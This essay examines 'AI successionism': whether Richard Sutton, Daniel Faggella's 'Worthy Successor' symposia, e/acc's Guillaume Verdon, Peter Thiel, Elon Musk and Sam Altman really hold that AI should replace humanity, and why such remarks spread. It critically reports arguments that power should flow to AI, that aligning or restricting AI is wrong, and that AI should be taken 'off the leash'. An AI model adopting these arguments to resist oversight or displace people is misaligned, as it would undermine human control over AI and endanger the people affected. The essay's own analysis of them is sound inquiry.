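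In Toronto, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objected instead to talk of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, saying there are "virtually zero instances of that in the historical record". That is disputable, since humans have wiped out many species, and Sutton's argument requires only that people lose power. Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance.

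### Why he thinks people should welcome it

Succession could be inevitable and still be terrible, as Hinton thinks it would be. Sutton told Patel that the possible futures include good and bad outcomes, and that he was asking how we should feel about them. A person could accept the four steps and reject his reasons for feeling good about succession, or the reverse.

He began by saying that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building an intelligent machine would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He then asked Patel to take "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, and planets to life. Living things are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Now they are producing designed things, which can design others in turn. He had described history this way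 before. The slides from about 2015 divide it into an "Age of Replicators" and an "Age of Design", and Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) shows that he used the second phrase in a keynote title about ten years later.

The universe has no preferences, so Sutton still has to explain why a later stage is better than an earlier one. Part of his explanation is that we will understand designed minds in a way that we do not understand our children's. His own research plans make this doubtful. On the slides he recommended designing only general principles and leaving data and computation to determine the rest. In 2026 he told an MIT audience that he was aiming for a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). The designers of such a mind would understand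 its learning algorithm, but they might know no more about what it had come to want than parents know about what their children want.

The same plan is hard to reconcile with the idea that the light of humanity would carry on in machines. A mind that begins with nothing of ours in it would have to learn human culture or do without it. Sutton could reply that children also begin without our culture and learn it from us, but children inherit a great deal from human evolution.

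Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard the machines as our offspring. We could be proud of them and celebrate their achievements, he said, or decide that they are not us and be horrified. Patel objected that kinship settles very little, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand the future to them. Sutton answered that most people already have no influence over who controls states or atom bombs, and that how they feel about change depends on how good they think the present is. He thinks it is "pretty bad". This doesn't meet the objection, because a person without influence can still suffer more under one ruler than another.

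Patel argued that even a Russian who was fed up with the tsar before the Bolshevik Revolution would have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer. Sutton gave some ground. He said we should try to make the future good, but without feeling entitled to it because we were here first. He also thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way, because other people will want it to go differently and fight over it.

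When Patel suggested giving AIs sound values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everybody accepts. Patel thought not, but said that honesty and a refusal to do harm could be taught without them. Sutton seemed to accept this and added a condition, which he called a very important point, that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That condition is hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is inevitable. If succession will happen whatever anyone decides, it will also happen to the people who refuse it. Sutton did not say what should become of them, and Patel closed the interview.

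In an interview IBM published in 2025, he was more comfortable with teaching AIs values. He compared them to children who learn compassion and fairness from adults who show these qualities, and warned that AIs treated as adversaries might resist.

### How strong are the claims?

Sutton has made claims of different strengths on different occasions, and they come with different conditions.

| Date | Occasion | Claim | Strength | Source |
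|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | Talk, with safety researchers probably present | Human-level AI is about 90% likely; conventional humans will matter less | Forecast | Sutton |
| 2015 | Talk | Would it be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life? | Acceptance, put as a question | Jacobin |
| July 2023 | Talk | "We should not resist succession" | Acceptance at least | Jacobin |
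| 2024 | Published interview | What matters about us can continue without biological humans | Acceptance | Jacobin |
| June 2025 | Public lecture, Singapore | Superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" | Preference | NUS |
| September 2025 | Podcast | Succession is inevitable and a reason for pride, but may turn out badly | Forecast, and preference for the good versions | Patel |

Sutton's remark to Jacobin about extinction is easy to misread in either direction. It shows that he does not aim to wipe people out, which separates him from anyone who would be glad to see them go. But he went on to say that the important things would survive without them. He was explaining the acceptance he had expressed in 2015, not withdrawing it.

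Sutton added a condition in the Journal essay, saying he could accept humanity's end "if it was really true" that humans were holding the universe back from being as good as it could be. That would be very hard to establish, because nobody knows how to measure the quality of a universe, and an AI that wanted us gone would be the least trustworthy judge. Sutton still treats yes as a possible answer. Many people would say that no such discovery could justify the loss of everyone alive, and he differs from them more on this question of values than on any forecast.

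In one sense Sutton also plainly intends to help succession along, because he works on building the kind of mind that he expects to succeed us. According to IBM, his half of the million-dollar Turing prize is going towards his vision of AI, for which he founded the Openmind Research Institute. But thousands of engineers are trying to build superintelligence, and many of them would hate to see it replace anybody. Building it is evidence of collaboration risk only if the builder knows that the result will work against people, or means to side with it when it does.

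### What repetition shows

Because Sutton has made his case repeatedly, we can rule out that he misspoke, that a hostile reporter invented his view, or that he was merely carried away by the mood of one evening. But ten deliveries of a speech count for much less than ten separate pieces of evidence, because a lecturer with a popular topic will repeat it whether or not he fully believes it. Sutton has joked about acting from habit himself. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he recalled continuing his research in 2003 while he had cancer and expected to die. He quoted a saying, which he thought was Benjamin Franklin's, that people nearly always do things from habit or vanity, and guessed that in his case it was habit.

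Sutton's forecast for human-level AI has stayed the same for ten years. In about 2015 he gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. In the IBM interview ten years later he gave one chance in four within five years and even odds within fifteen, which is the same forecast. Most people's forecasts moved a good deal in that decade, but he did not adjust his to suit the fashion, perhaps because he thinks the chatbots behind the excitement are a dead end.

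Sutton's answers to unscripted questions are better evidence of sincerity than his speeches, because a provocateur can repeat a shocking line for years without being able to explain it when calmly asked. When Patel asked him several times what he meant, Sutton qualified the claim, gave reasons for it and conceded that it could go wrong. He even found it strange that something so strongly felt should also be a choice.

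Hosts have nevertheless kept calling him provocative. Amii used the word for his 2022 keynote and Rifat for his Toronto presentation, and when Daniela Rus introduced him at MIT in 2026 she called him "a consistent and provocative voice". They meant it as praise, but the word describes how audiences react and is not evidence of whether he believes what he tells them. Rus's other adjective, "consistent", is more useful for judging that.

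### Technical, public and official audiences

Sutton says less about succession when he speaks to specialists. At a reinforcement learning conference in 2025, according to the notes of an attendee who blogs as galtay, he began by saying that superintelligent agents were coming and would be good for the world, then turned to algorithms. The Tech's account of the MIT lecture covers how machines could learn and includes no claim about who should inherit the world. If he were repeating successionist remarks to gain standing among AI researchers, these talks would be the obvious places to do it.

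With general audiences, Sutton talks more about what attitude to take toward the future. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that in Edmonton he recommended meeting an inevitable future with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He repeated the phrase in Shanghai, and it also appears in the abstract of *The future of AI*, his talk for a mathematics institute at UCLA. He told the Edmonton audience that philosophy was just a hobby and that he spent his days "in the scientific trenches". This may have been modesty, but it could also suggest that he holds these views less firmly than his technical ones.

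Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports on the keynote Sutton gave to open a conference in Shanghai. It presents his four steps as "four tenets", the last of which is that power flows naturally to the most intelligent agents. He made the same argument to Patel that month, but the Shanghai account doesn't use the word "succession" or mention bad outcomes. Either Sutton or the city's writer may have left them out. Sutton also said in the keynote that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it, a claim that suits a host government with large AI ambitions.

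Sutton made his gentlest statement to investors. On Sequoia's podcast, co-host Alfred Lin asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right for Oak Lab. "I don't think that's true at all", Sutton replied, adding that the world would become more interesting for humans. This does not strictly contradict his prediction that conventional humans would be "less important", but the tone is much softer than in 2015. He mentioned during the recording that he had talked to the hosts about investing that day, so he had a reason to be reassuring. He may also have mellowed, or been answering a different question.

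On the same podcast, Sutton complained that people think he has "a radical point of view" when he is only thinking in the ordinary way. He was talking about whether machines should keep learning after their makers release them, so the remark is not evidence that he was backing away from succession.

Sutton seems to have changed his emphasis for different audiences, but very little of his argument. In 2015 he talked about AI killing everybody, and in 2023 he used the phrase "displace us from existence". His large public keynotes in 2025 were milder, the opposite of what one would expect from someone who wanted to shock. Tact or concern for his reputation would explain the softening at least as well as doubt would.

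### Decentralised cooperation

Sutton's political views are the best guide to what kind of succession he wants. He prefers "decentralised cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, over any arrangement with a single authority or purpose. In Singapore he called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world", though in Edmonton he admitted that humans often "suck" at it. According to China Daily, he told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that humans and AI can coexist only if they respect each other, and that the benefits of technology should reach all intelligent agents. An AI that seized control of everything would be a clear example of the domination he objects to.

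But he applies the same principle to attempts to prevent this. In Edmonton, his examples of centralised control included letters calling for a pause, limits on computing power, and efforts to align AI with people's goals. Many safety researchers see these as the way to stop a misaligned AI. Sutton opposes them partly on safety grounds too. He wrote in 2015 that "super-intelligent slaves" would become "super-intelligent adversaries".

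Sutton's warning against enslaving AI is a fair point about controlling a hostile system by force, but it is weaker against alignment. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. People who work on alignment hope to build systems that want to behave well, and these would not be slaves by his definition. His other complaint, that it is arrogant to assume human goals are the best ones and unclear who should choose them, would still apply.

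As with Page, the danger is that Sutton is wrong about how free machines would behave, in which case his advice could leave people with fewer defences. But he argues for it in public, where others can answer him. He has held a successionist view for at least ten years and very probably believes it. The record contains no offer from him to help an AI against people, and no sign that he would want to. Patel, who questioned him hardest, never asked what he would do if a system he had helped build began to impose itself on people who had not agreed to it. Sutton's condition that change should be voluntary would commit him to opposing such a system.

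## Provocative events, online personas and status signalling

Sutton makes his case in lectures that anyone can compare from year to year. Other successionist remarks come from private parties and joke accounts, where people enjoy being shocking and it is harder to tell what they mean. Two sources have drawn particular attention: a series of symposia run by Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, and effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

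### The "Worthy Successor" symposia

In September 2025, Faggella gathered an invited audience at the New York Academy of Sciences to discuss a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond people that we would want it to replace us. A reporter described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The audience included staff from the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. To attend, the reporter had to agree to name only the keynote speakers.

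Faggella promised his audience "unpolite, uncouth" possibilities. He suggested that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than consciousness, which makes experience and moral value possible. He compared it to a flame, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. But he said that we may not be the best carrier, and that AI might spread the flame much further, with kinds of bliss and value that we cannot imagine. If so, he asked, shouldn't we let it? He said it would be silly to try to preserve the species as it is, and he contrasted "cosmic questions" with those that "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". The audience applauded loudly.

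The metaphor hides a gap in the argument. One torch can light another without going out. If AI can be conscious, that may be a reason to build conscious AI, but people would have a reason to give way only if the two could not coexist, perhaps because they need the same resources or because people would hold the machines back. The argument also depends on the machines being conscious, since handing the world to machines that are not would extinguish consciousness.

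Faggella's reasoning doesn't favour whichever AI arrives first. Anyone who accepts it should want to wait until there are good grounds for thinking that a particular machine is conscious and would do better than we would, which might take a very long time. By using the word "worthy", Faggella commits himself to this standard and separates himself from anyone who would help a misaligned AI simply because it was powerful, though the word doesn't specify who would judge whether an AI was worthy.

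In 2025 Faggella held another of these events, a party on the theme of the "posthuman transition", at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, which draws on Wired's report, quotes him explaining that he held it because people at the big labs "know that AGI is likely to end humanity" but their incentives don't permit them to discuss it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) This is a forecast and a complaint about secrecy. Plenty of AI safety campaigners would make the same complaint, although they would not hold a party on that theme.

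### Who was in the room

Not everyone on the guest list believed in succession. One speaker in New York, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". The Vox reporter also attended, and afterwards called for a new humanism to defeat the successionists.

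Faggella's joke is still some evidence about the other guests. If he was right, most guests rejected Carson's view, so an attendee is more likely to be a successionist than someone picked at random from the industry. But there are many ways to disagree with Carson. Vox found several camps among a couple of dozen guests who went for drinks after the talks. Some disliked the label "AI successionist". Some were transhumanists, who want to keep a version of humanity going with longer lives, sharper minds and perhaps uploaded ones. Others were posthumanists, who want our descendants to leave humanity behind altogether. People in all these camps could think that AI should be more than a tool, but only some could be content for people to disappear.

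Two of the guests on the balcony went further than Faggella had. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge itself with humans. People should then "take it off the leash", he said, and let it direct its own evolution, and therefore ours. He added that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from one of the major AI companies said cheerfully that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with no humans surviving. AI learned from human text, he reasoned, so the human spirit would live on in some sense.

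The biologist's remark is the more worrying guide to conduct because he proposed removing a restraint. The researcher claimed only acceptance, and only on the cosmic level. Many people are untroubled on that level that the sun will one day burn out, but would be very troubled to hear that it would happen this week. The researcher's reason, that the human spirit would be preserved, is also weak. A library preserves much of the human spirit, but few people would think a surviving library made up for the loss of all its readers.

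The guest list is hard to assess because the description comes from Faggella, who was promoting his own event. Futurism repeats his claim on LinkedIn that the San Francisco guests included founders of companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion, and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". But the claim suggests another reason for going. An ambitious engineer might accept an invitation to a clifftop mansion full of rich founders whatever the subject was, and might express agreement there without meaning it.

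### Based Beff Jezos

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded e/acc in 2022 and promotes it on X under the name Based Beff Jezos. The name is a play on Jeff Bezos and "based", internet slang for saying what you think without caring who minds. Verdon calls the movement a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. Critics most readily quote his statement that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

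A substrate here is the material a mind runs on, such as cells in humans or silicon in computers. Read literally, the sentence describes only what Verdon's movement does not care about. On the scale of forecast, acceptance, preference and intention, it expresses at most acceptance, a readiness to see intelligence continue in some other form. But this lack of allegiance could matter a good deal if fast AI development and human survival ever conflicted, because someone with no allegiance to biology would have no principled reason to choose survival.

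Vox says e/acc wants people to help the universe by building AI quickly "even at the expense of humanity". The last phrase is the reporter's own, and Verdon's quoted words don't go that far. It may still be a fair inference, since a movement that wants maximum speed and has no allegiance to biology has given up two of the usual reasons for caution.

Verdon could stand by the sentence and still, up to a point, be on humanity's side. He could like people, expect them to prosper among intelligent machines, and think that rapid growth is their best protection, all without giving biology any special standing. Saying so in an interview would soften the tone of the original line without contradicting it. To withdraw it, he would have to say that he would accept slower progress, or none, if the alternative were the loss of humanity. A reader who wants to know whether Verdon is a successionist should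 therefore look for his answer on that trade-off, not for expressions of goodwill. The answer would carry more weight if he gave it to e/acc's own supporters, who might be disappointed by it, than if he gave it to a worried interviewer.

Vox treats Faggella's circle and e/acc as parts of one successionist movement, but their positions lead to different advice. Someone waiting for a worthy successor has a reason to be slow and choosy, while someone who trusts the universe's drive towards intelligence is in a hurry. The person in a hurry may do more to bring about a bad succession than someone who openly wants a good one, even without having thought much about the end of humanity.

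Other people's association with e/acc is even weaker evidence of what they believe. Vox gives several examples. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen included e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company, which aims to build the world's most efficient computers. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me".

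Altman's post is a boast about speed. Tan gave up nothing to write his profile. His investment did cost money, but it is good evidence only that he expected the company to do well, since an investor who hated the idea of human replacement might want cheaper computing just as much. Andreessen's tribute is warmer but doesn't single out the sentence about biology. Vox nevertheless writes of tech heavyweights who have "embraced successionism" and who want to escape democratic control through space colonies or privately run cities, but wanting to escape government control is different from wanting machines to inherit the world. One of Vox's examples is Elon Musk, whom the same article presents as Larry Page's opponent in the argument about speciesism.

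### How a remark can earn standing without belief

Jasmine Sun takes what she calls an anthropological approach to the people building AI. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), an interview recorded that June, she describes a habit of "vice signalling" among them, which means showing off how little you care for conventional scruples. According to a summary by the interview's host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, applied to the sort of pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. People gain status by building something disruptive and giving it an alarming slogan. Sun's examples are the start-ups Mechanize and Cluely, and taglines about automating and replacing all human labour.

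Those taglines are about jobs, and a company that wants to replace every worker doesn't necessarily want to replace every person. But the same incentives could produce successionist remarks from people who don't believe them. Suppose a member of a group that looks down on caution says something shocking, and the others laugh and admire his boldness. They are rewarding his nerve, since they can't see whether he believes what he said. Others repeat the line until it no longer makes anyone stand out, so the next person who wants attention has to say something more extreme. In this way a group can move from "AI will do our jobs" to "it's fine if we die out" without its members changing their opinions about human survival.

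A remark made in such company carries little risk for the speaker, so it is weak evidence of belief, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one in five people in a group is a successionist. At a friendly party, 60 in every 100 successionists would say that humanity ought to make way, but so would 40 in every 100 of the others, for a laugh. A listener who hears the line should then think it about 27 per cent likely that the speaker believes it, up from 20. At a public meeting where the line brings boos, fewer successionists would say it, perhaps 30 in every 100, but only 2 in every 100 of the others would, so hearing it there should raise the listener's estimate to about 79 per cent.

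However, outrage from outsiders is not always good evidence that a speaker believes a remark, because he may welcome the outrage as a way to prove his loyalty to his own group. A gang member who tattoos his face gives up most ordinary jobs, which is strong evidence that he is loyal to the gang but poor evidence that he agrees with whatever the tattoo says. A technologist who posts that humans should go extinct, and loses friends outside the industry for it, may likewise be proving his loyalty to those inside it. To show belief, the penalty has to come from his own group, or he has to accept it when the group is not watching.

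The New York symposium's rule about names kept guests anonymous, so their remarks carried less public risk than those of Faggella, who spoke under his own name. Anonymity also meant they could not win public credit for daring, which removes one motive for exaggeration. They may still have exaggerated to win the approval of the other people on the balcony.

The penalty for shocking the public may be rising. The June interview with Sun also covers growing populist anger about AI, which has mostly led to protests and votes against data centres but has included a petrol bomb thrown at Altman's house. The anger she describes is more about wealth and power than succession. Still, founders have more reason to hesitate before joking about human obsolescence than they did a few years ago, so the remarks people still make will deserve to be taken somewhat more seriously.

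A remark can do harm even if nobody believes it, because it can make caution embarrassing, and an engineer with a real worry about a system may then keep it to herself. According to Qureshi's summary, Sun notes that very few people have the technical skill to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs matter enormously. Their social anxieties matter for the same reason. An AI company could become less safe because its staff were competing to sound unbothered, even if none of them wanted humanity to lose.

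### Telling a pose from a conviction

The most accessible test of sincerity is consistency across audiences, and it works best when the audiences want different things. Someone who says that humanity should make way at a San Francisco party, to a church group and to a congressional committee is probably not saying it to please them. Someone who says it only at the party may be sincere but tactful, so silence elsewhere is weaker evidence of insincerity than repetition is of sincerity.

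Follow-up questions help too, as they did with Sutton, especially about which successors would be acceptable and what should happen to people who refuse. Faggella does fairly well here. He has a step-by-step argument that includes a condition, and he let an opponent speak at his event. He is a market researcher, and the symposia bring him attention and useful contacts, but he has also gone to considerable trouble over the question, and it is reasonable to think he takes it seriously. The researcher on the balcony also gave a reason, but nobody reports having pressed him on it.

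Private records would be better evidence still, because someone writing a diary or a letter to a sister usually has no crowd to impress. A decision that makes sense only if the belief is real would also be strong evidence, such as a successionist turning down a lucrative job because it involved restricting AI systems that he thought deserved freedom. Joining or founding a fast-growing AI company doesn't test the belief, since money and curiosity explain it just as well.

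A slower test of sincerity is whether people keep a view over time. Fashions in Silicon Valley change quickly, and people who are only posing should drop a view once it stops winning them approval. Moravec passed this test over several decades. E/acc dates only from 2022, and powerful people have favoured it for much of that time, so most of its supporters have not yet had to choose between the movement and their standing.

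### Belief as relief

Signalling explains how people could make successionist remarks without believing them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the researcher Jan Kulveit, describes how people might come to hold such views sincerely without being persuaded by good arguments. Memetics is the study of how ideas spread from person to person, by analogy with genes. Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but he sets aside whether it is true and asks why people might find it attractive.

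Kulveit starts with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together. Most people who work on making AI more capable have heard the argument that it could be disastrous, because it is hard to see why we would stay in control of minds much more powerful than ours. They also want to think of themselves as good, and they keep doing the work. Kulveit adds other sources of discomfort. It is sad to imagine machines making human skill and achievement irrelevant, and dreadful to imagine a catastrophe. People don't like being on the losing side of history. The idea that technology might ruin everything also conflicts with a few centuries in which it has mostly made life better. He expects the strain to be greatest among those closest to the development of AGI, and to increase as AGI approaches.

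People in this position will welcome a story that makes the discomfort go away. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, they need to hear that they are heroes for working on AI, that they are on the right side of history, and that the future will be good. Successionism offers all of this. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, then the engineer building it is something like a midwife, and the end of human control is a success. The ideology draws on ideas that already exist, including contempt for human failings, sympathy for possible machine minds and a belief that history has a direction. Nobody has to design it, because people try out combinations of ideas and repeat the ones that bring relief.

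Kulveit regards successionism as one of the less common ways for AI developers to justify their work. More popular justifications are that it is better for the good guys to build AGI first, that one has to be close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk is not so high. These let a person keep the job without giving up on humanity.

The balcony researcher's remark fits this account well. He said, as a consolation, that the human spirit would survive in AI because AI had learned from human text. His employer trains AI, so the comfort he offered was his own industry's product. But he could have said the same thing to enjoy its effect on a journalist, and one sentence at a drinks party isn't enough to tell whether he was sincere.

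Kulveit proposes a mechanism but gives no data, and the mechanism explains some cases better than others. It doesn't account well for people outside the industry, such as the biologist, who have no guilt to relieve about building AI. It also doesn't explain where the idea came from, since Moravec was cheerful about succession in 1988, long before most AI researchers had to answer for the risks of their work. And some enthusiasts may never have felt the distress, because they assume that progress turns out well.

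A broader objection is that the same kind of argument could explain away the opposite opinion. Believing that AI will almost certainly kill everyone also has comforts, such as feeling that you know a terrible secret and being free from blame if efforts to prevent it fail. Those comforts don't prove the pessimists wrong, and the comforts of successionism don't prove Sutton wrong either. When a reader made a similar objection, Kulveit replied that the philosophy is so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and so tend to adopt reasons that suit what they already believe. He guessed that careful reasoning accounts for only a small part of the idea's spread. That is plausible for a slogan on X, but less so for someone like Sutton, who has been explaining his view in detail for ten years, whatever the faults in his explanation.

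The two accounts make different predictions. If successionist remarks are mostly signalling, they should be less common without an admiring audience, and people should quietly drop them when they go out of fashion. If Kulveit is right, believers should still hold the view in private, and those with the most to feel guilty about should be the most attached to it. Interviewing developers who have left the industry would be a useful test, since they no longer need the consolation or have colleagues to impress. If they still held the view, neither account would explain it very well, and the most likely reason would be that they found the arguments convincing.

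Someone who has repeatedly said something for effect, and has had to defend it, may come to believe it. He would then hold the belief sincerely, but without having faced any consequences for it. He might abandon it the first time an AI system seriously harmed people he knew, because it would no longer comfort him. Or he might hold it more firmly, because giving it up would mean admitting what he had helped to build.

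## Offhand answers, denials and clarifications

An answer to an unexpected question can be more candid than a prepared speech, but also easier to misread, because the speaker may not have decided what to say. The best-known case is a pause by Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir.

### Thiel's answer, line by line

In June 2025 Thiel appeared on *Interesting Times*, a New York Times podcast hosted by the conservative columnist Ross Douthat. According to Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive*, Thiel had just argued that people should try AI because the alternative was "total stagnation". Douthat then mentioned enthusiasts who hope AI will free them from their mortal bodies, either by creating a successor species or by merging mind and machine. He suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure,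 ending with "right?"

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes what followed. Thiel said "Uh", and Douthat pointed out that he was hesitating. Thiel said he didn't know, then twice began a sentence with "I would" and abandoned it. When Douthat remarked on how long the hesitation was, Thiel replied, "There's so many questions implicit in this". Douthat then asked more simply whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said "Yes."

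Douthat's two questions differ slightly. He asked the first straight after talking about successors and mergers, so "endure" could mean that people should go on much as they are. The second was only about survival. Someone who wanted people to turn themselves into something better might well hesitate over the first and answer the second at once.

Thiel's next remarks fit that explanation. He wanted technology to transform people radically and make them immortal. He brought up people who change sex and complained that "we want more transformation than that". He hoped people would be able to "change your heart and change your mind and change your whole body". This is transhumanism, which some of Faggella's guests also favoured. So within a minute or so, Thiel expressed a preference both for human survival and for changing humans almost beyond recognition.

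Whether these are compatible depends on what counts as human. Torres likens Thiel's aim to that of twentieth-century eugenicists and treats it as part of a project that would end humanity. If immortal beings with new bodies and new minds are a different species, then Thiel's "Yes" commits him to less than it seems to. But much also depends on how people get there. Few would call it extinction if everyone alive could choose the change and remembered their old life afterwards, but most would if a handful changed and the rest died out. Douthat didn't ask about either issue, at least in the part of the exchange that made the news.

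On its own, Thiel's pause suggests that he has unusual ideas about humanity's future. Douthat's wording made yes the easy answer, and a person with ordinary views would have given it without thinking. But Thiel went on to describe his ideas, and they are enough to explain the pause, so it adds little to what he said.

### Reports of the hesitation without the answer

Complex put only the hesitation in its headline but included Thiel's "Yes" in the article. Other outlets left out the "Yes" altogether. In 2026, The Daily Beast's *Vance's Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are 'Sleepwalking Into Armageddon'* described the podcast as the interview in which Thiel "struggled to answer whether humanity should survive". He did struggle, but the article doesn't mention that he then answered yes.

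Know Your Meme's *What's With All The Memes About Peter Thiel Being The 'Antichrist'?* (2025), published four days after the interview, made more serious mistakes. It reports that when Douthat asked Thiel whether he hoped the human race would survive, Thiel replied that he wasn't "opposed to that". Those words are not in the transcript, and they make his plain yes sound grudging. The article also places this question after a tense exchange in which Douthat asked whether the Antichrist wouldn't use the tools Thiel was building. The chapter list on the podcast app Fountain shows the reverse order, with "How will the human race evolve? Should it?" starting at 35:23 and the part about the Antichrist at 43:40. The wrong order makes Thiel seem already rattled by the Antichrist question when he is asked about human survival.

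Jokes about the episode probably reached more people than the video did. Know Your Meme reports that the episode had a little over 180,000 views on YouTube in its first four days. One post on X, which pretended to sympathise with a guest facing "tricky gotchas" such as whether he hopes humanity will continue to exist, got more than 48,000 likes in one day, and usually only a small fraction of a post's viewers like it.

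### Rival readings of the pause

The harshest reading is that Thiel was considering whether extinction might be better. In Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love*, Mike Brock, a former technology executive, wrote that Thiel was "genuinely weighing the intellectual merits of human extinction" and that the pause was a "computational delay". Brock leaves out Thiel's "Yes". He could be right that Thiel is detached, and he gives other examples, such as Thiel describing his backing of Donald Trump as a kind of bet. But the pause doesn't show what Thiel was thinking, and Brock doesn't explain why Thiel would start talking about immortality if he was weighing the case for extinction.

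Alexander Stern, an editor at Commonweal, dislikes Thiel's politics as much as Brock does, but he attributed the hesitation to "a peculiar and particularly zealous faith in progress", not to a murderous wish. He points out that Thiel regards death as a problem to solve and complained in the same interview that few millennials dream of living forever. Thiel's remarks before and after the question support Stern's reading. Life extension had come up well before the pause, in a part of the episode that begins at 11:30.

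Two other writers connect the pause with Thiel's fear of world government. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a sympathetic column by someone who has followed and interviewed him for fifteen years, says that of course he wants humanity to survive, but that he objects to people who use survival as an argument for handing power to a global elite. In infoLibre's *Peter Thiel, el Apocalipsis y el Anticristo*, a Spanish critic also thinks Thiel would rather risk a catastrophe than accept a world state, and finds this alarming. The critic misreports Douthat's question as whether humanity should survive a hypothetical cataclysm.

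A friend and an opponent agree about Thiel's politics, and they are probably right, since he has lectured on the subject for years. But Stern's explanation of this pause is stronger than theirs. Douthat's preface was about successors and mergers, and Thiel answered by talking about bodies. If he was worried about a global elite, he did not say so then.

Thiel enjoys provocation, but his fumbling answer to Douthat probably wasn't an attempt to shock, because he would hardly have ended on "Yes" if it were. It also looks nothing like the prepared paradox he offered in a 2026 interview, reported in Cybernews' *Peter Thiel says evil can be "quite good" for progress*. There he warned that he was about to get into trouble, then argued that "evil" and "bad" are different opposites of "good", so an evil person may at least be competent. None of the later coverage quotes Thiel explaining the pause,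 so the best evidence of what he meant is still what he said in the following minute.

### Musk's bootloader

Taken literally, Elon Musk's remark about humanity as a "bootloader" is more alarming than anything Thiel said, but it has caused far less outrage. A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, prepares it to run the main system, and then has nothing left to do.

Musk first used the image on 3 August 2014. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces the post: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." Musk added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable, so he was expressing both a forecast and a fear. The same day he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of very capable AI, and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear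 weapons. Later that year he said that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", according to Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*.

Musk later repeated the image in calmer language. An undated online profile quotes him as saying that you could "sort of think of humanity" as a bootloader, because silicon circuits could not have evolved without biology to get them started. He was describing how digital minds could come to exist, without saying whether they should.

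In April 2025 Musk returned to the idea on X, writing that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". He introduced this as something he had mentioned several years before, but he left out "hope" and "unfortunately", which had made the original a warning, and "just", which had left room for humanity to be more than a bootloader. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay on the two posts, asks whether Musk had given up, but also finds something like wonder at a cosmic process in the later post.

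Read alone, the 2025 post is a forecast that someone frightened, resigned or pleased could have written. Arena's writer goes on to argue that building superintelligence might be the purpose of human life, which is much closer to successionism, but Musk's post doesn't contain that argument. Musk had told Axios that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, and in 2026 he was still telling a court that he cared about humans more than AI. Fear is therefore the most likely attitude behind the post. Resignation is also possible, since by 2025 Musk was running his own AI company, and someone who has decided that the outcome is inevitable has less reason to hold back.

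### Altman's "The Merge"

Sam Altman used Musk's image in *The Merge*, a short essay he posted on his blog in December 2017, when he was one of OpenAI's leaders but not yet its chief executive. He mainly predicted that people and machines would merge gradually, and said this had already begun, since phones and social media feeds were shaping what people did and felt. He also thought superhuman AI would arrive unless we destroyed ourselves first.

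Altman wanted a merger because he feared conflict. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, he argued, they will fight. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everybody on one team. Otherwise, he said, we would serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. He called for the world to take the matter more seriously and start coordinating.

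In the essay, Altman expects superhuman AI, fears that it will supplant us, and hopes for a merger. A reader who quoted only the bootloader phrase would attribute to him the outcome he was trying to avoid. His idea of a merger is also vaguer than it sounds. The forms he mentioned ranged from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot, and such a friendship would do little to settle whether the human or the chatbot was in charge.

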